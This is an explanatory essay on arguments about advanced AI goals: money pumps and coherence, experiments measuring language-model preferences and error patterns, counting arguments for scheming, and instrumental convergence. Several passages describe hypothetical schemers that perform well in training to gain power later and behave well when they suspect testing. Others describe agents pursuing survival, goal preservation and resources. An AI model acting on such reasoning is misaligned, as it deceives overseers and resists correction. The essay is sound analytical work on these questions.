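The usual reason is that agents that break the axioms can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to trade any fruit for one it prefers. It starts with a cherry and 100 cents. A trader sells it a banana for the cherry and a cent, then an apple for the banana and a cent, then the cherry for the apple and a cent. The agent has its cherry back, but only 97 cents. After 33 rounds, it has the cherry and one cent.

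The agent saw every trade as an improvement, yet it would have been better off refusing them all. A series of trades like this is called a money pump. No utility function fits the agent's preferences, because it would have to assign a higher number to the apple than to the banana, to the banana than to the cherry, and to the cherry than to the apple.

Violations of independence allow a subtler pump. Many people prefer a certain $24 to a 33 in 34 chance of $27, but also prefer a 33% chance of $27 to a 34% chance of $24. Suppose an agent with both preferences has a 34% chance of reaching a second stage, where a switch determines whether it gets $24 for certain or a 33 in 34 chance of $27. The switch is initially set to the certain $24. Before the draw, the agent is comparing a 34% chance of $24 with a 33% chance of $27, so it pays a cent to change the switch. If it doesn't reach the second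 stage, it has wasted that cent. If it does, it now prefers the certain $24 and pays another cent to change the switch back, so it has spent two cents to return to the original setting.

An agent that foresaw this could leave the switch alone, but it would then be acting as if it had preferred the $24 all along, which is how an agent with consistent preferences would behave. Believers in the coherence argument expect agents in general to behave more consistently as they learn to avoid such losses.

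### From avoidable losses to consistent agents

The argument has three steps. An agent that breaks an axiom would accept some series of deals that leaves it worse off by its own standards. A capable agent would not keep accepting such deals, so it must meet the axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then shows that a utility function can describe its choices. The second step is a prediction about real systems, and most of the dispute is about whether it is true.

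Yudkowsky's version of the prediction is more modest. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues that strong and general optimisation should remove any behaviour that is clearly worse than an alternative that takes little computation to find. People would then be unable to predict the agent's remaining inconsistencies. This applies the idea of efficiency to the agent's preferences, and it allows for inconsistencies too subtle for any human to find.

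An agent with inconsistent goals could become more consistent in several ways. The Arbital article describes an agent whose shifting desires lead it to take taxi rides in a circle, until it notices the wasted fares and changes its habits. Its programmers might also notice and not want to pay for the rides. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives competition as another cause, since agents that waste less would have an advantage over those that waste more.

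Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival will have gone through strong, general optimisation. Even if such optimisation always produced consistent agents, his estimate would leave a 25% chance that the argument does not apply.

AI Impacts also expects the process to stop before agents become perfectly consistent, when further consistency would take more resources than the benefit justifies. Suppose an agent's inconsistencies lose it one cent per thousand decisions, and checking a decision for consistency costs a tenth of a cent. Checking all thousand would cost 100 cents to save one, so the agent would do better to stay slightly inconsistent. This wouldn't undermine a forecast that needs only rough consistency.

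### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion is empty even if the argument works. For any agent, we can list what it would do in every situation, then define a utility function that awards one point whenever the agent does what is on the list and nothing otherwise. The agent will always get a perfect score. A robot that only twitches therefore maximises expected utility, though nobody would say that it has a goal. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

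The fruit trader's victim can be defended in the same way. If it values a life of trading fruit in circles, it spent its 100 cents well. The money pump causes a loss only if the agent cares about what it ends up with. Allowing utility functions to score only snapshots of the world would rule out this defence, but it would also exclude ordinary goals such as winning a race without cheating, which depend on how the final snapshot came about. If utility functions can score whole histories, saying that a system maximises expected utility rules out no behaviour, so it doesn't predict what the system will do.

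Yudkowsky replies that training would not produce a preference for going in circles. Training that rewards an AI system for the results it achieves will penalise strategies that waste steps, just as evolution selected against animals that wasted energy. This is a good reason to expect consistent preferences about results, but it rests on how systems are trained and does not follow from the axioms. Shah can accept it, because he was disputing the claim that the theorems by themselves imply goal-directed behaviour, and he thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems for other reasons.

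*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that Shah's argument is technically sound but contends that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goals. Simplicity is one possible connection. The delivery robot's utility function has a short description, "it delivers as many parcels as it can", which predicts what the robot will do when a road closes. By contrast, "it does whatever is on the list" predicts nothing until someone has written the list. Shah expects that an agent with an explicit utility function would usually be goal-directed, since the function has to be fairly simple for the agent to store it. But applying this to a particular system again requires evidence about that system, because an agent can meet all four axioms without having a simple goal.

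### Agents that cannot compare everything

Tarsney doubts that optimisation would turn agents into expected-utility maximisers, and cites two other philosophers, Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales, as critics of the argument. Thornley objects that writers on AI safety had for years appealed to nonexistent theorems to claim that any agent must either act like an expected-utility maximiser or risk choosing a strategy that is worse, by its own standards, than another available one. Thornley checked the theorems they cited and found that von Neumann and Morgenstern's does not concern such losses. The complete class theorem does, but its proof assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money pumps also concern losses, but they work only if the agent responds to the offers in a certain way, and it might not.

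Thornley thinks the assumption fails for completeness. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It breaks the completeness axiom, and no utility function can represent it, because the album would have to be worth the same as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar, even though the egg plus a dollar is better than the egg alone.

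A trader can try to pump this agent. The agent starts with the egg and the dollar, and the trader offers the album in exchange. Since the agent doesn't prefer either, it might accept. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album, and the agent might accept that too, leaving it a dollar poorer. If it decided each offer by a coin toss, it would lose the dollar a quarter of the time.

But the agent's preferences never require it to accept, and Thornley proposes that it protect itself by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg and the dollar would therefore keep the album rather than accept the egg alone. He argues that an agent which knows what offers are coming can always follow this rule without acting against its preferences. Such an agent avoids every money pump of this kind without being an expected-utility maximiser.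 This may also weaken the case for the other three axioms, because the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who published a money pump for each axiom in 2022, assumed completeness in his pumps for those three.

One reply is that the rule gradually makes the agent look as if its preferences were complete. Once it has swapped the egg and dollar for the album, it treats the album as better than the egg alone, as an agent with complete preferences might. After enough choices, an observer might find no gaps left in its preferences. Part of the forecast would then hold, but the ranking the observer sees depends on the order of the offers. If the same agent had started with the album, it might have swapped it for the egg alone, and then swapped the egg for the egg and dollar. Someone who knew all its preferences but not the order of the offers could not predict whether it would end up with the egg or the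 album.

The money pump does not show whether a powerful and useful AI system would have such gaps in its preferences. Thornley wants designers to create these gaps deliberately, so that an agent would have no preference about whether people shut it down and no reason to resist.

### Whether anyone would run the pump

Bales objects that an agent with exploitable preferences might never meet anyone who exploits them. It would then lose nothing and face no pressure to change.

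In a toy calculation, two kinds of trading program begin with equal shares of a market. One kind has consistent preferences and keeps its money, while the other has cyclic preferences and loses 1% of its money whenever an exploiter finds it. If an exploiter finds it every day, the inconsistent kind holds less than 1% of the total after 500 days. If this happens on only one day in a hundred, it still holds about 49%. The programs are identical in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes entirely from how often exploiters find the inconsistent kind.

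Inconsistent preferences can also cause losses when nobody exploits them. A robot that prefers depot A to B, B to C and C to A will run down its battery driving between them. *Agency and Coherence*, a forum essay, applies this to the way developers train AI systems. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a system to improve its performance. *Agency and Coherence* describes the resulting pressure towards coherence as weaker than the pressure from a world full of scheming rivals, but predicts that it will add up over enough training. Bales's objection therefore weakens the argument without refuting it, and a forecaster still has to estimate how much a given inconsistency hurts performance in training.

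John Wentworth, an independent AI researcher, has proposed a research programme that asks which structures a selection process such as evolution, training or a market tends to favour across a broad range of environments. This has an advantage over asking what a rational agent must do, because an answer has to name the process and what it rewards. Training a model to predict human text rewards it for reproducing human inconsistencies along with everything else people write. Training it to complete long tasks with checkable results penalises wasted steps only when they affect its score. A developer may use both methods on the same model, so it is hard to predict how consistent the result will be.

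### Measuring the preferences of language models

Researchers can measure consistency directly in language models, the systems behind chatbots. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote a list of 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The list contains 124,750 possible pairs, so they concentrated on the most informative ones. They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options.

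Next, they tested whether a utility function could explain the answers. Because models sometimes answer the same question differently, they gave each outcome a range of utilities in the shape of a bell curve, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the standard bell curve. If *x* has a mean of 1.0, *y* has a mean of 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 73% of the time. The better this formula predicts answers that were not used to fit it, the more consistent the model's preferences are.

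It predicted larger models' answers better. Larger models also had firmer preferences and fewer cycles. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like the one with the fruit, compared with 25% for random answers. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes. In 20 short scenarios, they tended to value a situation by its likely results. This pattern disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by making hard work reduce the chance of a promotion.

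The models were less consistent when they could answer freely. One question was which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire. The share of answers that matched the model's highest-ranked option grew with scale and exceeded 60% in the largest models, though many still did not match. The models also only had to name a painting, which is much easier than carrying out a long plan to save one.

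The format of the test may also hide the inconsistencies that matter to Thornley, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" has no answer available for outcomes it cannot compare. For some pairs, models answered "A" whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues treated this as indifference and counted it as an even split, which made their formula more accurate. They supported this reading with an example in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, chose between a car and a sum of money. It always chose the car over $1,000 and always chose $10,000 over the car, but at $3,000 it answered "A" in both orders. A preferential gap would explain this pattern as well as indifference does. To tell them apart, one would have to add a small sum to the $3,000 and see whether GPT-4o immediately started to choose the money, as it would if it were indifferent.

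The source of the consistency is also unclear. Larger models had utilities more similar to one another's, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because developers train them on much the same text. A model could learn from human writing that a kayak is better than an asteroid strike without any pressure to avoid money pumps. In that case, the results would show that large models have fairly consistent preferences but would not support the coherence argument's explanation for them.

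### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at what models do when they fail. If a model consistently pursued the wrong goal, it should go wrong in the same way each time. If it was merely erratic, its mistakes should vary. To separate the two, they repeated each task, usually at least 30 times, and split the average error into two parts:

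error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance measures how much its results scatter around their average. For example, two archers might always miss the target by 3 metres. The first always shoots 3 metres to the left, so her bias² is 9 and her variance is 0. The second shoots 3 metres to the left or right equally often, so his average is on target and his squared error of 9 is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total squared error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first archer and 1 for the second.

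Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the higher their error-incoherence, which is the share of their error that comes from variance. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, but difficulty alone does not explain the result, because longer attempts at the same task had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones and about the same success rate. This does not prove that long reasoning causes erratic mistakes, since a model whose reasoning is already erratic may also take longer.

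Model size had a mixed effect. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more systematic. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the models got larger, they ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the correct target faster than they learned to move toward it reliably.

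Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes less erratic. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 60 and a variance of 40, and a larger one has a bias² of 5 and a variance of 15. The larger model has a fifth of the total error and its answers vary less, yet its error-incoherence is 75%, compared with 40% for the small model. It would be misleading to summarize this as "larger models are more incoherent."

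Some of the scatter is also easy to remove. Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance start out equal, averaging 32 answers would cut error-incoherence from 50% to about 3%. They point out that actions in the world can rarely be averaged this way, since a system usually can't return to the starting point and try again. But a system that detects and corrects its mistakes could reduce variance similarly.

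Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their choice of tasks limits how widely this prediction applies. For exam questions and software repairs, developers train for a goal close to the one they want. If developers trained a system towards the wrong goal, greater skill would make its behaviour more consistent but would not correct the goal, so bias could become the main source of error. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that research on badly specified goals becomes more important.

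### Whether the two sets of results conflict

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues) found more consistency in larger models, while *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele and colleagues) found that consistency often fails to improve with size and gets worse on long tasks. These findings are compatible because the papers measured different things. *Utility Engineering* measured how models rank outcomes described to them, and averaged repeated answers to find a stable ranking. *The Hot Mess of AI* measured the variation between attempts, which that averaging removes. A model could choose working software over broken software every time it is asked, and still break the software in a different way on each attempt.

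The two groups do disagree about the future. Mazeika and colleagues think models are acquiring value systems that will increasingly guide what they do, whereas Hägele and colleagues doubt that failures on complex tasks will serve any stable goal. A stable ranking is not enough to forecast what an AI system will bring about over weeks of work, because the system must also follow that ranking through a long series of actions. On this point, the evidence from long tasks and from the museum question supports the expected-utility assumption less than the rankings do.

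That evidence may not hold for newer models. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, and better error correction would make models less erratic on long tasks. Neither study tried a money pump, in which a model makes a series of trades during a long task and has something to lose. Such a test would measure the avoidable losses that are central to the coherence argument. Adding small sums to some of the offers would show whether the model is indifferent between them or unable to compare them.

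## Arguing from the number of possibilities

An agent with perfectly consistent preferences could still have almost any final goal, so the coherence argument doesn't tell us what an AI system would want. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares look for "easy calls", which are features of the future that people can predict confidently without knowing the details. For example, we can predict that a lottery ticket will lose without knowing how the buyer will choose the numbers or which numbers will come up, and that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without tracking the molecules around it.

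In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk lists the claims that the book treats as easy calls, including the claim that a superintelligence will not dutifully serve its creators. Quirk likes the idea of easy calls, but objects that the comparison with physics hints at the confidence people have in a law of nature. Whether the claim about AI deserves similar confidence depends on why the lottery and ice forecasts work.

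### Why the ticket loses and the ice melts

A lottery in which players choose 6 numbers out of 49 has 13,983,816 possible combinations. If all of them are equally likely to be drawn, a ticket has a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of winning the jackpot. How the player chooses makes no difference, because the choice is no evidence about which combination will be drawn, as with the random player in the five-move game. A forecaster can therefore ignore whether the player uses birthdays or lucky numbers, but needs to know that the draw is fair. If a faulty machine repeated last week's numbers half the time, anyone who played those numbers would win about every second draw, even though the number of possible combinations would be the same.

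A smaller fault would hardly matter. If it made your combination 1,000 times more likely than average, you would still win only about once in 14,000 draws. So the forecaster doesn't need exact probabilities, only good reason to think the draw doesn't enormously favour your ticket.

The ice cube works in a similar way. If a box holds 100 gas molecules that move independently, and each is equally likely to be in either half, the probability that all of them are in the left half is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. About 96% of the time, the left half contains between 40 and 60 molecules. But if the molecules stuck together in one clump, they would all be in the left half 50% of the time. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to divide the molecules between the halves in both cases, and only their probabilities differ.

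The molecules in a mixture of ice and hot water can share their energy in vastly more ways once the ice has melted. Physicists assume that an isolated system, left alone for long enough, is equally likely to be in any of the microscopic states its energy allows. More than a century of measurements agree with calculations based on this assumption, so physicists can make predictions by counting states.

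### The same argument about AI goals

Yudkowsky and Soares make the parallel argument on their book's website to explain why an AI would pursue a goal other than the one its developers trained it for. They write that "there are many ways to perform well in training". An AI trained to paint a barn red might end up with a preference for bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks. Each of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to different behaviour in other situations. Since most of the goals that fit the training are not the intended one, the AI will probably have one of the others.

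Yudkowsky and Soares cite evolution as a precedent. It "trained" humans to reproduce, yet few people try to donate to sperm and egg banks. In an online poll, they asked whether people would pay $1 for a million children to be born with one of their chromosomes each. This would pass on as many chromosomes as having about 21,739 children, but about 49% of more than 1,500 respondents declined. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously. Even if evolution is a good precedent, it is only one case, and it differs from AI training in many ways.

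Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for a system that remains capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its developers trained it for. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a proof that this may happen when the training environment is ambiguous between goals. Like the orthogonality thesis, the proof concerns what is possible. For a forecast, each goal *g* that fits the training data needs a weight w(*g*), which represents how strongly the training process favours it:

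P(*g*) = w(*g*) / Σ w(*h*)

where the sum covers every goal *h* that fits. Suppose 1,000 goals fit the data and one of them is intended. With equal weights, the system has the intended goal with probability 0.1%. If training favours the intended goal 8,991 times as strongly as each of the others, the probability is 90%.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines how many possible goals could produce a schemer, an especially worrying kind of AI system. A schemer performs well in training because it expects this to help it or other AI systems gain power later, which would serve some longer-term goal. A model that wanted to maximize paperclips, staples or happiness over all time could have this reason to perform well. A model that isn't a schemer needs a more specific goal to score well, such as the intended goal, something closely correlated with it, or the reward itself.

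According to the "strict counting argument", training will probably produce a schemer because more of the high-scoring goals belong to schemers than to other models. Carlsmith does not rely on this argument, because it assumes that all those goals are equally likely, and training may favour some kinds of model over others. He compares the problem to guessing where Bob went for dinner. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican restaurant, counting restaurants equally gives a 91% chance that he ate Chinese food, while counting cuisines equally gives 50%. Neither figure is a good estimate if Bob loves Mexican food.

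Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy counting argument". There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals still matters a little. He would take less seriously the idea that a model performs well in order to get its developers a raise, because very few goals would lead to that. He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal". He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed systems trained with methods like those of 2023, and said the number came from his gut.

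He also explains why training might not produce a schemer even if schemer-like goals vastly outnumber other goals. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of training could halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps could overcome that ratio, and a large training run might have over a million. However, this works only if something in training favours models that aren't schemers. Two models that give identical answers get identical rewards, so the non-schemer's advantage would have to come from something else, such as not needing the extra computation a schemer uses to scheme.

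### The same count predicts that networks overfit

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) answer with an argument of the same form that reaches a false conclusion. A neural network overfits when it memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to generalise, because an overfitted network can give almost any answers to new examples, while one that generalises has to give particular answers. By the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce overfitting.

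They count the possible functions for networks that learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions, or ways to assign an answer to every problem. Of these, 19,999^99,999,008 answer all 992 training problems correctly, a number with more than 430 million digits. A function chosen at random from this group would have a 1 in 19,999 (0.005%) chance of getting each new problem right. Yet the trained networks generalised to new problems.

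Training can also reach the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set. These networks were almost perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. A network trained normally scored 98.5%, even though many of the bad networks were close to it.

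Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that you should give every possibility equal probability when you have no reason to favour any. It works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. In other cases, the probabilities can depend on how you describe the possibilities.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and a chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle, is chosen at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how it is chosen. It is 1/3 if you choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole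 disc. Each method spreads probability evenly over something different. Someone who counts AI goals also has to choose what to spread probability evenly over, and ignorance about AI gives them no basis for that choice.

One commenter replied that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any way of counting, unless someone set the probabilities to favor them. The post's author answered that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, presumably very few produce legs, yet a great many animals evolved them. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* similarly compares the counting argument to that of creationists who count the possible proteins, find that hardly any would work, and conclude that the working ones couldn't have evolved. Neither natural selection nor AI development picks at random. But AI developers need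 some way to tell which networks are good, and a goal that makes no difference in training gives them little to select on.

### Counting networks instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has used counting arguments himself, replied in the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay that they had counted the wrong things. He gave the example of fitting a line through some points. Many different programs compute the same line, because adding comments or unused code to a short program doesn't change what it does. There is therefore more than one way to learn the line, even though it may seem that there is only one, compared with a huge number of ways to memorise the points.

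Another commenter made a similar point about memory. If a program has 1,000 bits of memory and storing the training points in a table takes 600, the other 400 can vary, so 2⁴⁰⁰ programs memorise the points. If the line takes only 100 bits, 2⁹⁰⁰ programs compute it, 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many. Even if each program is equally likely, one that fits the points will almost certainly have learned the line. A correct count therefore predicts that networks generalise, and the overfitting example refutes only the version of the argument that counts functions. Belrose and Pope replied that they saw no reason to expect reasoning about such idealised programs to apply to neural networks.

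Hubinger's reply preserves the counting argument but gives more weight to goals that a network can represent with fewer of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, instead of treating all goals as equally likely. In a later exchange about the essay, Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, described simplicity and counting as two aspects of the same thing. The instruction "the goal is", followed by whatever happens to be in memory, is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", and almost anything in memory would be the wrong goal. This argument assumes that a network stores its goal in something like a slot, separate from the skills it uses to pursue it.

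Belrose and Pope doubt that trained networks will have such a slot. They think a network learns many habits that depend on context, and that a goal is just how people describe the resulting behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that gets operation plans from a language model and picks the one with the lowest predicted risk of a lawsuit. If the system searched through enough plans, it might pick one in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than one that prevents lawsuits in some cunning way. The example shows that an explicit target inside a system can be a poor guide to what the system does, but AI systems could still have goals. People also have many habits, and they still book flights because they want to get to New York.

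Carlsmith defended the hazy argument by replying that failure in one case doesn't discredit this kind of guess. If Bob went golfing last week in a city with ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, you learn that he likes golf, but little about where he eats. Similarly, the rarity of overfitting in networks is evidence about scheming only if whatever makes training avoid overfitting also makes it avoid schemers.

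Belrose and Pope need some such connection for their own forecast, which puts the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". They argue, for example, that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must abruptly change its behaviour when it notices a chance to escape. This evidence is relevant, but they present it only briefly. Rejecting the counting argument removes one reason to think scheming is likely, but a figure as low as theirs needs much stronger evidence that scheming is unlikely.

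### What researchers know about inductive bias

A training method's inductive bias is its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) measured this bias in small networks that could represent 2¹²⁸ different functions. If all the functions were equally likely, a network with random parameters would represent any given one with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Even in a version with an unusually weak preference for simple functions, the simplest ones were about 10²⁵ times more likely than that. The lottery forecast would still hold if it were off by a factor of 1,000, but a probability estimated by counting functions can be off by far more.

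Much of this bias seems to come from the network's design rather than from gradient descent. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reviews experiments in which researchers drew random parameters until they found networks that fit the training data. Those networks also did well on new examples. So most parameter settings that fit the data also seem to generalise, which supports Hubinger's view of what to count.

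*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that a preference for simple functions improves generalisation only when the data follow a pattern that is simple in a similar sense. We therefore can't tell from a good record on exam questions or photographs whether the goal people intend is simpler, for a network, than the alternatives, and so whether the preference would favour it. Developers also improve that record by changing the training data when a network generalises badly, but they can do this only if they notice the problem.

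Researchers did notice the problem in one well-known case, a program trained to play the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program ignored the coin and ran to the right. Placing the coin randomly in just a couple of percent of training levels fixed this. A participant in the later exchange about Belrose and Pope's essay noted that an astronomical number of strange rules would also have fitted those extra levels. The program still learned the intended one. Byrnes thought this gave little reassurance about systems that understand their own training, because a schemer would also give the right answers on the extra examples, and the CoinRun program was far from being able to scheme.

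Brown and Young (2026) measured the bias over goals directly in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They rewarded small programs for reaching an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, such as a red cross. "Go to red things" and "go to crosses" would both earn full reward, so a forecaster following the principle of indifference would give them equal probability. Brown and Young then put 108 of these programs in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs. Shape generally influenced the programs' choices more than colour did.

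The programs' choices were also fairly consistent. When Brown and Young scored each object using some of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object a program would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Many of the programs trained on one object and then another, and kept some of their preference for the first object's features. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the training order could significantly change the final preferences. Counting the networks that fit the final stage of training would miss this, because the result also depends on where that stage began. The programs were tiny, the mazes were simple, and the researchers knew the alternatives in advance, but the results show that researchers can use measurements instead of assuming that every possibility is equally likely.

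Other evidence concerns whether the features of good behaviour are independent. Suppose an acceptable goal needs 100 features, each with a 50% chance of being right. The chance of getting all of them right is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ if they are independent, as with the gas molecules, but 50% if they are always right or wrong together, like molecules in a clump. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that language models they had trained to write flawed code also produced statements that they were Nazis and behaved badly in other ways. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, find this slightly encouraging because training a model to behave well in one respect might improve it in others, but they see it mainly as evidence about relatively weak AI systems. The result does make it harder to justify multiplying many small probabilities together, at least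 for current models.

### What it would take to match the physics

To forecast AI goals the way physicists forecast melting ice, researchers would first have to define which goals count as acceptable. Almost any guess will miss a precise target, but a close guess may be good enough. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, its true chance of heads is probably not exactly 0.6, but it is very likely within 0.03 of that. This doesn't settle whether an AI system with nearly the intended goal would be safe, which may depend on how powerful the system is.

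They would then need the probability that a particular training process produces an acceptable goal. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) presents a method that could form part of this calculation. It estimates how likely randomly drawn parameters are to give a network that behaves almost exactly like a particular trained one, and has been applied to a language model with 31 million parameters. To compare goals, researchers would have to add up these probabilities over all the networks with each goal, and correct for the effects of training order that Brown and Young found. Doing this requires a way to recognise a network's goal, including how the network would act in situations unlike its training.

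Repeating the whole training process would be a more direct test. If 300 independent runs all produced acceptable goals, researchers could be about 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Nobody is likely to train the largest models 300 times, so the evidence would have to come from smaller ones, and researchers would need to show that the failure rate doesn't rise with size. They would also need a way to identify a model's goal without relying on its behaviour in tests, because a schemer would behave well whenever it thought it was being tested and would be counted as a success.

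## Which subgoals most final goals share

A forecaster who cannot say which goal a training process will produce can still ask what the possible goals have in common. If almost any goal gave an agent a reason to keep operating, the forecaster could predict, without knowing the agent's final goal, that it will try to keep operating. Bostrom's prediction from convergent reasons is based on this idea. His instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that some subgoals help with a wide range of final goals.

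Bostrom credits the idea to two papers that Stephen Omohundro published in 2008. Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would try to survive, keep their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracted these tendencies. He called them "basic drives". Bostrom kept the argument but avoided the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that the system feels. The argument requires only that the system can work out what would serve its goals.

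### Four subgoals and their exceptions

An agent that wants something to happen in the future can usually do more to bring it about if it still exists then. This gives it a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. The reason is weaker for software that can copy itself, because it could accept the loss of one copy as long as another system with the same goal remained. Bostrom therefore regards keeping the goal as more fundamental than keeping any particular machine running.

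The argument for goal preservation is similar. An agent that wants paperclips can expect fewer of them if it stops wanting them, so it has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals. Bostrom lists several exceptions. If others can inspect an agent's goals, it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that they will trust it to keep a deal. It might also change its goals because others may reward or punish it for having them. It might already want to become more compassionate. It might also delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of storage and will rarely affect its decisions.

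Better reasoning generally leads to better decisions, which gives many agents a reason to improve themselves and gather information. But improvement is not always worth the resources it takes. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need to be clever, and one that is never offered bets that exploit its slightly inconsistent beliefs loses little by having them. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He thinks the reason to improve is strongest for an agent with nearly unlimited goals that could become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it liked.

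Resources such as matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any goal, given good enough technology. Even the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips might lead an agent to keep acquiring them. Once it had made the paperclips, it could use extra resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but an expected-utility maximiser would continue as long as no other action had higher expected utility. The argument fails for an agent that lacks the technology to use the resources, or that would have to take them from rivals as strong as itself.

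These exceptions show that a subgoal may not be worth pursuing even if achieving it would help. Gallow observes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Risk can also make the attempt a mistake. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of reaching its goal, and extra resources would raise this to 70%. If trying to get them carries a 20% risk of ruin, trying lowers its chance to 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, so it should not try. Predicting whether an agent will pursue a subgoal therefore requires knowing what it would give up and risk by trying, which varies with its goal and situation.

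### One outcome against a choice of two

The phrase "a wide range of final goals" is also too vague to give a probability. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replaces it with a count. In the smallest case, one action leads to outcome A, and the other leads to a choice between outcomes B and C. Suppose each agent's utilities for the three outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. All six rankings of the outcomes are then equally likely, and A comes first in two of them, so one third of agents take the first action and two thirds take the second.

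More agents in this example take the second action because either of its two outcomes could be their favourite, not because they value choice for its own sake. If the action led to a choice of *n* outcomes instead of two, the share of agents taking it would be *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 99% when *n* is 99.

The result depends on the draws being independent. If B and C were the same room painted in different shades, and no agent cared about paint, every agent would give them the same utility and only half would take the second action. The draws must also come from the same distribution. If developers had trained the agents to like A, counting outcomes would predict the agents' choices poorly.

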